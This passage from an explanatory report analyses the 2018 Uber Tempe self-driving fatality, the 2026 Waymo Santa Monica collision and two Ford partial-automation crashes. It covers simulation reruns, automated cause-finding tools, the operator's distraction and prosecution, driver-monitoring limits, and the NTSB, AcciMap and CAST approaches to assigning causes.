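Better braking could have changed only the last 1.2 seconds. To test what would have happened if its software had correctly interpreted the scene sooner, Uber also simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, six months newer than the one in the car. The simulation used the same surroundings and Herzberg's known positions.

The newer version detected her and classified her as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path, began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided her. Four seconds before impact, the car was about 76 metres away. By the same calculation as before, stopping in that distance takes average braking of about 2.6 m/s², well under half of Uber's limit. Predicting her path this early would have made it an ordinary stop, and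 the emergency rules would not have applied.

The result is plausible, but it comes from the company with the most to gain from it. The NTSB attributes the figures to Uber and does not describe repeating the simulation. Uber's engineers had also had six months to study this crash, so the new version should be expected to pass a simulation of it. It may still fail with a pedestrian who walks differently or carries something else.

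The rerun also doesn't show which software change led to the different result. Uber had altered the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to allow for people crossing the road outside crosswalks. But the newer version also labelled Herzberg correctly, which neither of those changes explains. Separating the effects would take a series of reruns, each with one change.

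### Automated searches for a cause

Working out by hand what would have prevented a crash is slow. The components of a driving system exchange more than a hundred messages a second, and a single message from the planning component can contain over a thousand numbers. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the Tempe crash. The predicted path was wrong, but the fault could have been in the prediction component or in the perception component that gave it the wrong label. The planning component may also have been unable to cope with jaywalkers.

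Wan and colleagues test a suspect component by replacing it with a perfect one, because removing it would leave the next component without the input it needs. A simulator holds every object's true position, type and future path, so their tool can generate a faultless component's output and pass it to the rest of the system. If the collision no longer happens with perfect perception, perception was responsible. The tool then narrows the search to a single message.

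The researchers tested the tool on real bugs in open-source driving software and on faults they planted themselves. It found the right component and message for every real bug. Across the tests, it correctly narrowed the search to one message in more than 98% of cases, within 20 minutes.

Outsiders can't repeat the exercise for Tempe because Uber's software is not public, and the exercise might not identify a single cause there. With perfect perception, the software would have consistently classified Herzberg as a pedestrian and could have projected her path from her movement. With perfect prediction, the wrong labels would not have mattered. Either replacement would probably have prevented the crash. Unlike a fault that researchers plant in one place, a real failure may not have a single correct answer.

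In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) alter both the surroundings and the software's settings. Their tool replays an accident in a simulator and looks for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents it, such as moving one car slightly. This identifies the object that set off the accident. The tool then compares the software's internal messages in the runs with and without the accident to find the module where they first diverge. Finally, it restores the original surroundings and searches that module's settings for the smallest change that prevents the accident.

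Until shortly before the accident, the car must also follow almost the same path as it originally did. Otherwise the tool could prevent every accident by leaving the car parked.

In one example, a research system called LAV stopped in a roundabout behind a red truck that, from that angle, looked a little like a red traffic light. The software estimated a probability of about 0.2 that it should brake, which was above its braking threshold of 0.1. Removing the truck or raising the threshold prevented the stop, but raising the maximum speed did not. Another example resembles Tempe more closely. Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source driving system, hit a car moving at 0.98 m/s because the software treated anything slower than 0.99 m/s as stationary. Lowering that threshold to 0.5 m/s prevented the collision.

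Feng and colleagues tried the tool on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types and found a responsible setting for ten of the types. Narrowing the search to one module was essential, since Apollo has 1,114 settings and a search through all of them found nothing in 12 hours. Feng and colleagues report that this reduced the search by 85.8% on average, but that is an unweighted average over Apollo's four main modules, including the control module, which caused none of the accidents. The solved Apollo cases were in the planning and prediction modules, where the reductions were 80% and 84%, which is still a great help.

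The researchers also checked for side effects by running the changed settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs. The cars completed more of their journeys than before. This partly addresses the worry about hindsight, though 200 near-copies of known scenes are a narrow sample of driving.

The two failures are more relevant to the Tempe crash. In one type of accident, another vehicle hit the stationary automated car from the side or behind. In the other, the car had no workable route to its destination and drove into a kerb or some plants. No setting could prevent either because the software had no feature for handling the situation. Uber's software likewise lacked a feature it needed to handle jaywalkers. A search of its settings might have shown that changing the jerk limit could have softened the impact, but missed the absent feature.

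The method also needs software with separate modules. If one neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, the tool can still find the object that triggered an accident but not the part of the software that went wrong. Even with modules, an engineer has to work out why a setting mattered. Every accident in the study was simulated, partly because companies don't share their data from real ones.

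### What an attentive driver could have done

The NTSB also estimated that if the operator had been watching the road, she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

The range reflects uncertainty about when an attentive driver would have seen Herzberg. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, at 350 feet, but the car was then near the end of a curve and had not come out from under a highway bridge. Drivers on a curve mostly watch their own lane, so the Board did not assume that a driver would have noticed a person off to the side. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact. Herzberg had just entered the next lane, where a driver scanning the road would normally look.

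The Board calculated that the car would take 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph with maximum braking. An attentive driver could therefore have stopped short of Herzberg by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the radar detecting her.

Those figures are probably too cautious. The Board appears to have subtracted the whole stopping time from the time to impact. But a car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time, so the driver can start braking later. Using the Board's own speed and braking rate, the stopping distance is about 70 feet. On the straight, that leaves 173 feet, or 2.7 seconds at 44 mph, before braking has to begin. Counting from the radar's detection, it leaves 280 feet, or 4.3 seconds.

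American road designers commonly allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to notice a hazard and begin braking. On that basis, a driver who first saw Herzberg on reaching the straight would just have stopped in time, and one who reacted somewhat later would have hit her at a much lower speed. This supports the Board's finding that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the calculation assumes full braking from the start and leaves out the time a person supervising an automated car needs to decide whether the car is about to brake by itself.

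The same method gives a rough estimate of how much Volvo's warning would have helped. If it had sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, the operator would have had about 1.3 seconds to look up, understand what she saw and brake fully, which some people would manage but many would not.

### The Santa Monica collision and the choice of human driver

Most people watching the road in Tempe would have had time to react, so the choice of hypothetical driver hardly matters there. It matters a great deal for the non-fatal Santa Monica collision of January 2026, in which a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old.

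The car had dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school at about 8:30 in the morning, turned left and driven up the next street at 17 mph. According to the NTSB, which had video from the car and from a school security camera, five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large Chevrolet in front. The car braked but hit her near its right headlight.

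Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The company called this "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of its system. Waymo didn't name the model in the post or give the assumed reaction time. Peer review of a model also doesn't check the inputs a company uses for a particular crash.

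If both drivers brake equally hard, at 8 m/s², the claimed difference between 14 mph and 6 mph comes from starting to brake about a quarter of a second sooner. A computer could well react that much faster than an attentive person, so this limited claim is believable.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated-vehicle safety, objects to the comparison itself. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a careful and competent driver would have slowed down before the child appeared, because a child stepping out between cars is an ordinary event at school drop-off time. He thinks Waymo's comparison resembles the company's published model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Such a model measures how well a driver responds once a hazard is visible, not how the driver approached it. Koopman made the same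 complaint about the robotaxi company Zoox, which had called contact with a suddenly opened car door "unavoidable" earlier that month. A careful driver who sees someone park on a busy shopping street may slow down or move over before the door opens.

Reflexes are a poor guide to safety. Young drivers react faster than old ones but have much worse safety records, as Koopman pointed out in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026).

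Waymo's figures also provide a test of Koopman's argument. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. Waymo's car slowed from 17 mph to 6, so it would have stopped before reaching the girl from any speed below √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. Waymo's hypothetical human driver, reacting in 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², would have needed to be driving a little slower, at somewhere between 13 and 15 mph, to stop in time. These are the author's estimates, and they assume that the girl came into view at the same distance. They suggest that driving 2 to 4 mph slower would have helped more than the computer's faster reaction.

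It is less clear that a careful driver would have been going that slowly. The limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, and the Waymo was well below it. That doesn't fit Koopman's picture of a robot that drives obliviously at the posted speed. But the car had just turned out of a junction and may not have finished accelerating. A 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet before the point of impact, less than two seconds' drive at 17 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give the car's speed inside that zone.

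Both comparisons are legitimate, but they test different things. Waymo holds the approach speed fixed and varies the reaction, which is a fair test of the car's emergency braking. Koopman varies the approach, which is a better test of whether the car was driving sensibly, and an investigation into the cause of the collision has to cover that too. The insurers' crash-rate study instead compared robotaxis with the average driver. That average includes distracted drivers who speed past schools, so a car could have a much lower crash rate and still be going too fast for a particular street.

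NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" as it approached, given the nearby school, the time of day and the children around (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The agency also plans to examine how the software is meant to behave in and near school zones, including whether it keeps to the speed limits. NHTSA wrote that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB, working from the video, wrote that she got out of a car in a queue at a stop sign. The difference matters because several cars waiting outside a school, with children getting out of them, are a clearer warning than one double-parked vehicle.

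Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including footage of what the child was doing before she emerged. The footage would help outsiders judge when a careful driver could first have anticipated the danger. The NTSB had the video when it published its preliminary facts in March 2026, but had not yet determined a probable cause.

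## Investigating the human supervisor

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the Tempe crash or made it less severe. Investigators therefore had to find out what the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was doing instead of watching the road, and why.

NTSB investigators first considered inexperience, fatigue and impairment. Vasquez had a valid licence, had completed Uber's three-week training and had taken the route 73 times with the system in control. Her work and phone records showed she had time for at least seven hours' sleep before the shift. A police officer trained to recognise drug impairment examined her at the scene and found no grounds for a blood test, so she was not given one. The NTSB ruled out all three explanations, although without a toxicology result, its finding on impairment depends on the officer's judgement.

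### Where the operator was looking

The test car had a fleet-monitoring camera that faced the driver's seat. In video from about 15 minutes before the drive, Vasquez takes a phone out of a backpack and puts it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet and out of the camera's view. Investigators timed her glances towards that spot during the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. She looked down for nearly 11 minutes, or 34% of that time. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. It happened on the first loop of the route, on the stretch of North Mill Avenue where the car later hit Elaine Herzberg.

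In roughly the last three minutes before impact, the supervisor looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final glance, which was not unusual for that trip, began 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted about 5 seconds.

The video shows the direction of Vasquez's gaze but not what she was looking at. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat. She also said she had been using the tablet, but its log contradicts this.

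The supervisor's personal phone had several video-streaming apps, and Tempe police obtained records from the companies that ran them. Her account had streamed a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 pm. The crash happened at 9:58, after 39 minutes on public roads, so the show was already playing when the car left Uber's site. The Board concluded that her personal phone had visually distracted her throughout the trip.

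### Watching or listening

Vasquez's lawyers said that police had confused her two phones. In their letter to the prosecutors, *Demand For Dismissal*, Kratter and Morrison (2022) argued that she was only listening to the show, the singing contest *The Voice*. They said her personal phone lay on the passenger seat and played the sound through the car's Bluetooth, which Uber allowed. The phone near her right knee, they said, was her work phone, on which Uber required her to follow a constant stream of messages from headquarters. They added that anyone could tell the phones apart in the video by their different-coloured cases, and that Uber encouraged operators to listen to shows and podcasts to stay alert.

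The streaming records show that the programme played, but not whether Vasquez watched it. A detective told the grand jury that he had counted at least 166 looks towards her right knee and had sometimes seen her smile or laugh while looking there. That fits a television show better than work messages, but she could also have been reacting to something she heard. The defence's account conflicts with what Vasquez told the NTSB about where both phones were. It is also hard to reconcile with Uber's written policy, which banned operators from using phones. The prosecutors replied that she could present her account at trial, but there was no trial.

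The dispute matters much more for assigning blame than for explaining the crash, since her eyes were off the road in either version. If the lawyers were right, Uber had given the car's only operator a task that required her to look down, and the Board was wrong to name her personal phone in its finding of probable cause.

### Why people stop watching a system that works

The NTSB called Vasquez's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The term means a decline in performance when someone does not monitor an automated system closely enough, usually because the system seldom fails. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial control rooms, in air traffic control and in aviation crashes. The NTSB had already found it in the grounding of the passenger ship *Royal Majesty*, on which it reported in 1997.

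Complacency tends to be lower when the monitoring task is simple, and it also depends on how often the automation fails. The Board cites 1982 work by Davies and Parasuraman, which found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. If a system makes a mistake every few minutes, its supervisor quickly learns what happens when she looks away. If it makes one mistake a month, she can look away hundreds of times without consequence, and each time gives her a little more reason to think that looking away is safe.

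Better software can therefore worsen supervision, possibly by enough that more errors go uncorrected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test car makes 100 dangerous errors over some distance and its operator misses 5% of them, so five go uncorrected. If engineers reduce the errors to ten but the operator then misses 60%, six go uncorrected. In practice, the gain from better software may well be larger than the loss from worse supervision, but a developer cannot assume that the danger will fall in proportion to the software's errors.

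The NTSB's 2026 report on the Ford crashes cites experiments on a related effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2019) showed people short clips of driving, half of which contained a hazard. Viewers needed less than half a second of video to detect hazards with 80% accuracy. When Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022) put hazards in only 1% of the scenes, viewers missed 57% of them, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious. The participants were looking for hazards in a laboratory, not supervising a car for an hour, but the results suggest that a person who expects nothing to happen may miss a hazard even while looking at the road.

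Studies on real roads have found that when partial automation is on, drivers use phones and other devices more and look away from the road for longer at a time. Some of the difference may come from when drivers choose to turn the feature on, since a driver on a quiet motorway might feel able to look away even when driving manually.

It is less clear how well complacency explains Vasquez's behaviour. The Board's Ford report distinguishes unintentional disengagement, such as mind-wandering, from intentional misuse, such as texting or watching videos. Her show was playing before she reached a public road, which suggests her attention had not merely drifted, and the Board described the 26.5-second glance as deliberate. But complacency can also affect a decision made in advance. In a concurring statement, Bruce Landsberg, then the Board's vice chairman, asked why anyone would behave like this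 and offered her 73 earlier trips as an explanation. This is plausible but difficult to test on one person, and some people also use their phones while driving ordinary cars.

The NTSB had already reached similar conclusions about drivers of consumer cars. In May 2016, a car using partial automation hit a tractor-trailer near Williston, Florida, and in January 2018 another hit a stationary fire engine in Culver City, California. The Board included the drivers' inattention and overreliance on the automation in the probable cause of both crashes. In the Mountain View crash of March 2018, the driver was playing a game on his phone.

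### San Antonio: short glances at the road

Uber's camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. The Fords that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia in 2024 had a camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's eyes and triggered alerts automatically. This system failed to keep either driver's attention on the road, for different reasons.

The San Antonio driver, aged 44, was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The stationary Honda ahead had been in his line of sight for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at his speed of nearly 75 mph. Street lamps lit the road, and another driver had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda. The San Antonio driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention, and he declined, through his lawyer, to be interviewed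 by the NTSB.

The monitoring system recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Looking at | Duration (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver watched the road for one second in total, in glances too short for him to recognise a stopped car and react. The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It issued an alert only after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and looking ahead for 0.2 seconds normally restarted the count. In principle, a driver could keep looking away for 4.9 seconds and glancing up for 0.2, watching the road about 4% of the time, without ever hearing an alert.

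Limiting the length of each glance would not have solved the problem. NHTSA's design guidelines for in-car devices recommend that no glance away from the road exceed two seconds, and all three of the supervisor's glances at the screen were shorter than that. But even fairly short glances can delay a driver's response. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, a hazard appeared only after the driver had looked back at the road, leaving about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. After glances away of more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond, and some crashed. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they took an average of 1.5 seconds, and none crashed. The drivers in the study were steering, so the times may be different for someone supervising automation.

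The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates cars for safety, sets a stricter standard for its top scores. The system must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds and detect repeated short glances that add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Such a system might well have warned him sooner, although the records don't show whether he looked at the road long enough to reset the count.

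An extra warning might not have been enough. The Ford had given the driver two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each with a chime and a message on the instrument panel. Within three seconds of the second alert, he was again looking mostly at the screen. More frequent alerts would have given him more chances to notice the Honda, but he could have responded to each one by glancing up and returning to his directions.

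### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

In the Philadelphia crash, the system placed the 23-year-old driver's gaze on the windshield for the last five seconds before impact and rated her attentive with high confidence. But she hit a stationary car at 72 mph without braking or steering.

Alcohol was part of the explanation. About three and a half hours after the crash, a hospital measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of her blood serum. Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, so investigators divided the figure by 1.2. They then added the amount her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 grams per decilitre an hour. They estimated that her blood alcohol level at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. A separate blood test also found the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, but nobody documented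 when the sample was taken, so the result is weak evidence of her condition at the wheel.

She may also have been using a phone. In the system's only image of her, from two seconds before impact, her forearms were resting on the steering wheel and her left hand was holding a dark object with straight and curved edges. The object was mostly out of the frame, but it looked like a phone. Her phone records showed no call or text at that moment, but they would not have included social media or most other apps, and investigators never had access to the phone itself.

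The NTSB tested whether the camera-based monitoring system could classify a driver as looking at the road when he was looking at a phone. In November 2024, investigators sat a volunteer in a parked Mach-E at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan. They adjusted the steering column and his posture until the live picture matched the image from the crash. Ford simulated the system's activation and connected a screen that showed how it classified his gaze. The volunteer then looked at a series of markers, with and without a phone above the steering wheel, and said "done" each time his eyes were on the target.

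| Target | No phone | Phone upright | Phone sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | – | Windshield | Windshield |
| Top of steering wheel | Instruments | – | – |
| Lower part of windshield | Windshield | Windshield | Windshield |
| Just below windshield | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments on the right; alternated with windshield on the left |

The system was good at distinguishing glances at the windshield from glances at the dashboard, but whenever the driver looked at the phone, it classified him as looking at the windshield. The camera faced him from the steering column, so it could estimate the direction of his eyes, but an upright phone between the top of the wheel and the windshield was almost completely outside its view.

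This small test used one driver, who was three inches taller than the woman in the crash, and the published results give one classification for each target and phone position. They show that the system could miss a phone there, but not that she was reading hers. A drunk driver might also stare straight ahead and fail to react. The NTSB's probable cause cites both impairment and distraction "likely from cell phone use", and attributes the distraction to overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. The car's alert 26 seconds before impact supports the idea that her attention had been elsewhere, because it came after she had looked away for at least five seconds.

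The Board asked Ford to change the system in its new vehicles so that it adds up short glances away from the road and distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. It also asked NHTSA to require both abilities in all new cars with Level 2 automation. Ford's system was still better than those that infer attention only from the driver's hands on the wheel, because hand position shows even less about what the driver can see.

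### The prosecution of the Tempe operator

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. To avoid a conflict of interest, its prosecutors passed the case to Yavapai County for a decision on charges. On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain the decision further. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family.

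The same letter recommended that Tempe police investigate Vasquez further, according to *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash* (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019). Because Uber was no longer a potential defendant, the conflict of interest was gone and the case returned to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020.

In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years from 28 July and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. It left the offence "undesignated", so the court can later classify it as a felony or a misdemeanour. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing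 another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. It doesn't require proof that the defendant caused a death, and because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether she had caused Herzberg's.

Polk cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB published its findings on the company's safety culture, and the timing may have mattered. Her office gave no reasons, so it is impossible to tell whether she thought Uber had committed no crime or only that prosecutors could not prove one.

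### Who should answer for a predictable lapse

After the plea, Maricopa County Attorney Rachel Mitchell said that Vasquez "was responsible for the operation of a vehicle on our city streets", in a statement quoted by Gizmodo. There are good reasons for this view. Watching the road was the main part of Vasquez's job. Uber had gone over its phone ban with operators in their first week of training, and Arizona law forbids drivers to watch television. Vasquez also had good reason to expect someone like Herzberg. Trainees practised on a closed course, looking out for motorised dummies that crossed away from crosswalks, and she told investigators that she routinely met jaywalkers during tests.

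*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether Vasquez, or anyone, could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. That expectation would be unreasonable, but Vasquez needed to react instantly only because she had been looking down until the last second.

The first argument against Uber is that it could have known its operators would monitor the automation poorly. The Board summarised decades of research on monitoring automation for failures by saying that "humans are very poor at this task". Uber nevertheless designed its software to leave emergencies to the operator. It had also removed the second person from the car and seldom checked the video. Vasquez was not the first operator to break the phone rule. Uber had caught 18 others in the eleven months to February 2018, and had dismissed nine and retrained the rest.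 After the crash, it installed cameras that alert operators within seconds if they look away. Ford's cars show that such technology was feasible but needs careful design.

Uber could not have predicted which operator would look down, or when. But if an operator was badly distracted on only one in a thousand of the fleet's roughly 50,000 trips on this route, that would be 50 trips. The true rate is unknown because Uber checked the video infrequently, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, so the 18 cases are a minimum. They show that Uber knew about the problem, but not that most operators in Vasquez's position would have done what she did.

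That uncertainty matters more for judging Vasquez than for judging Uber. It would be hard to call her conduct exceptional if nearly every operator eventually looked away for long periods, but she would be more blameworthy if only a few did. Either way, Uber needed to protect the public from operators who looked away.

The research on complacency also implicates Uber more than it excuses Vasquez. It explains why a supervisor's attention fades, and it gave Uber a reason to plan for that. It is a weaker defence for Vasquez if she was watching a television show that she had started before the drive. Even her lawyer, Albert Morrison, said at the plea hearing that she shared responsibility with the state government, Uber and Herzberg, according to 12News. Landsberg accused Uber as well as Vasquez of automation complacency, because the company had decided that it did not need a second person when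 testing seemed to be going well.

The two Ford drivers had no employer to share the blame, but Ford had decided what counted as paying attention. This matters little for the Philadelphia driver's drinking, which would have been dangerous in any car. It matters more in San Antonio, where the driver had ignored the point of two alerts but spent the last five seconds before the crash doing something Ford's system accepted as attentive driving.

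## Moving from a sequence of events to a set of causes

Counterfactual tests leave an investigator of the Tempe crash with too many causes. An attentive operator, Volvo's automatic braking or better path prediction would each probably have saved Elaine Herzberg or made the impact less severe. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reports that police calculated she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to be clear of the car. That takes about half a second at a normal pace, so a slightly longer wait at a traffic light earlier in the car's trip would also have prevented the crash. Nobody would list the traffic light as a cause, because changing it would not make the next crash less likely. Investigators need some principle for choosing among the conditions that pass the test, and their choice affects whom they ask to change.

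### How the NTSB reached its findings

The NTSB began by ruling out inexperience, fatigue, impairment and mechanical defects. It also judged the emergency response timely, as police arrived six minutes after the crash and firefighters four minutes after that.

The Board then examined the remaining possible causes, mainly through the counterfactual tests of the operator's reaction time and Volvo's braking. It had less evidence about Herzberg's own role. She could have seen the car's headlights from 350 feet away, and her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicated impairment. But investigators could not tell whether she failed to notice the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to slow down. They found only that drug use was "possibly" the reason for her unsafe crossing.

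Safety culture, meaning the shared values, attitudes and competencies behind an organisation's approach to safety, was harder to test. No simulation can show how the drive would have gone at a company with a better culture, so the Board inferred a poor one from a pattern of omissions. Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan and no safety department. Its policy required drug tests, but Vasquez had never taken one for the company, even after the crash. The Board had already ruled out impairment, so it cited the missing tests only as a sign that Uber did not enforce its own rules. These omissions are fair evidence of the company's habits, but the main evidence that those habits mattered on the night is that supervisors had video of the operators and rarely watched it.

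On 19 November 2019 the Board adopted 19 findings and a formal determination. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, because her personal phone had visually distracted her throughout the trip. It listed five contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators
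- Uber's lack of adequate ways to deal with their automation complacency
- the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk
- the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing

The Board attributed all three of Uber's shortcomings to its inadequate safety culture.

### The choice of the operator as probable cause

The Board did not set out a rule for separating the probable cause from the contributing factors, but its treatment of the software suggests that it took the probable cause to be the failure of the last safeguard that could still have worked. It left the software's failure to recognise Herzberg and the one-second delay in braking out of the determination. It expected an unfinished system to make mistakes, so it concentrated on the safeguards that should have caught them. With Volvo's braking system switched off, the last safeguard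 was the operator, who wasn't looking.

But the Board also considered human supervisors unreliable, and called Vasquez's distraction typical. If the software and its supervisor were both likely to fail, it seems inconsistent to treat one failure as expected and the other as the cause. Visual Expert, a website on human factors (the study of how people perceive, decide and work with machines), calls the Board's conclusions "highly surprising" for much the same reason. The Board also found that Uber's safety culture had contributed to Vasquez's extended distraction, which means that a contributing factor helped to bring about the probable cause.

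The best defence of the Board for singling out Vasquez's conduct is that she did more than let her attention drift. An operator who was trying to watch the road would still have had a fair chance of seeing Herzberg. This is a good reason, but it fits badly with the Board's description of the distraction as typical.

Robert Sumwalt, then the board's chairman, instead emphasized Uber's safety culture, describing the failures of the software and the operator as symptoms of that deeper problem. Landsberg, the vice chairman, began his concurring statement by refusing to call the crash an accident, because it was "predictable and avoidable".

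The Board's recommendations are closer to the chairman's view than its finding of probable cause is. None of the six asked operators or pedestrians to behave better. Two were addressed to NHTSA, even though the Board had not listed it among the contributing factors. The recommendations show what the Board thought should change better than the probable cause does.

### AcciMap

Safety researchers have developed methods that don't require investigators to identify a main cause. One of the best known is AcciMap, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997. He thought safety in a complex system depends on decisions at every level, from the people doing the work up to the government, and that accidents often come from ordinary decisions that combine badly. One of his examples was an oil truck that crashed and spilled its load into a reservoir.

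Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, published in the journal *Safety Science* in 2019, applied AcciMap and seven other methods to the Tempe crash. The AcciMap took four steps:

1. They listed the people and organisations that shared responsibility for safety and arranged them in eight levels, from equipment and environment at the bottom to international influences at the top. This gave 19 actors.
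2. They worked out what each actor had done, or failed to do, that influenced the crash. This gave 39 decisions, actions and events.
3. They drew arrows between the items that had affected one another.
4. They looked for possible changes at every level and came up with 21 recommendations.

The lack of international and national standards for testing automated vehicles is at the top of the map. It left Uber without technical guidance. The decision to test in Arizona is lower down. Uber had planned to test in California but argued that it needed no permit with a driver on board. California's regulators disagreed and revoked the cars' registrations, and Arizona's governor encouraged the company to test there instead.

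The map's most useful addition to the NTSB's account is the median between the two carriageways, where Herzberg began crossing beside a brick path that looked like a walkway. The NTSB described the path, the signs telling pedestrians not to cross there, and the city's replacement of the bricks with rocks after the crash, but none of its 19 findings concerns the path. Stanton and colleagues treated the path as part of the cause, noting that it lay on the direct route to a homeless shelter, and recommended fencing off medians where people naturally cross. The NTSB never established how Herzberg had reached the median, so the path's influence on her is uncertain. A fence would still be worth considering because it would also protect people from cars with human drivers.

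### STAMP and CAST

The American engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a control problem. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens when the people, rules and machines that should control a hazard fail to do so. CAST (Causal Analysis using Systems Theory) is the procedure for applying the model to an accident. The analyst identifies the hazard and maps everyone and everything that should have controlled it. The analyst then checks each controller for control that was missing or badly carried out, and for feedback that was missing, late or wrong. Finally, the analyst explains why each controller acted as it did, given the information and assumptions behind its actions.

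In Tempe the hazard was a test car heading towards a person with nothing to stop it. A short CAST analysis, using the NTSB's facts, might look like this:

| Controller | Means of control | What was inadequate | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's software | Braking and steering | Held back braking for a second, then planned only a gradual slowdown | Discarded Herzberg's earlier positions when her label changed |
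| Operator | Taking over from the software | Braked only after impact | Looking down; no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Uber's managers | Rules, staffing and supervision | Relied on a phone ban and one person per car | Had video of operators but rarely reviewed it |
| Arizona | Power to restrict or stop testing | Set no special conditions for tests with a person on board | Received no application or safety statement from Uber |
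| NHTSA | Safety standards and guidance | Had no standard for automated driving | Safety self-assessments were voluntary, and it published no evaluation of them |

The controllers' assumptions explain much of the table. Uber's engineers allowed the software to hold back in an emergency because they expected the operator to step in, and its managers assumed she would be watching. On 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash, Arizona began to require a written safety statement from companies testing cars with nobody inside, but not from companies with an operator on board. NHTSA's guidance only "encouraged" developers to consider whether monitoring the driver's engagement was reasonable and appropriate. Safety at every level depended on an attentive operator, but nobody routinely checked that she was paying attention.

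This analysis gives the operator as much weight as the NTSB did, but for a different reason. It focuses on the people who relied on her and could have checked whether that reliance was justified. Arizona had the power to intervene, as it showed eight days after the crash, when the governor had the state's transportation department suspend Uber's testing.

### Where the methods agreed and differed

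All eight methods that Stanton and colleagues tried identified Herzberg's crossing, the operator's distraction and Uber's disabling of Volvo's automatic braking. They differed mainly in how far beyond the scene of the crash they extended. A sequential plot only put the events on a timeline. A fault tree, which works backwards through the conditions that had to coincide, also included the operator's eight-hour shifts, repetitive work and isolation. A classification scheme from aviation extended to Uber's failure to identify risky behaviour in its test programme. Only AcciMap and CAST covered every level up to government. CAST also included Volvo's decision to let Uber disable the braking.

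Stanton and colleagues rated AcciMap the best of the eight methods. But they scored the methods partly against Rasmussen's own principles of how accidents happen, and acknowledged that AcciMap's high score on these was perhaps unsurprising. They scored practical qualities, such as ease of use, from their own experience. AcciMap also does not capture one of Rasmussen's principles, that systems drift from safe to unsafe over time. An analyst could use it to record Uber's move from two operators to one, but not to show how the margin of safety had shrunk.

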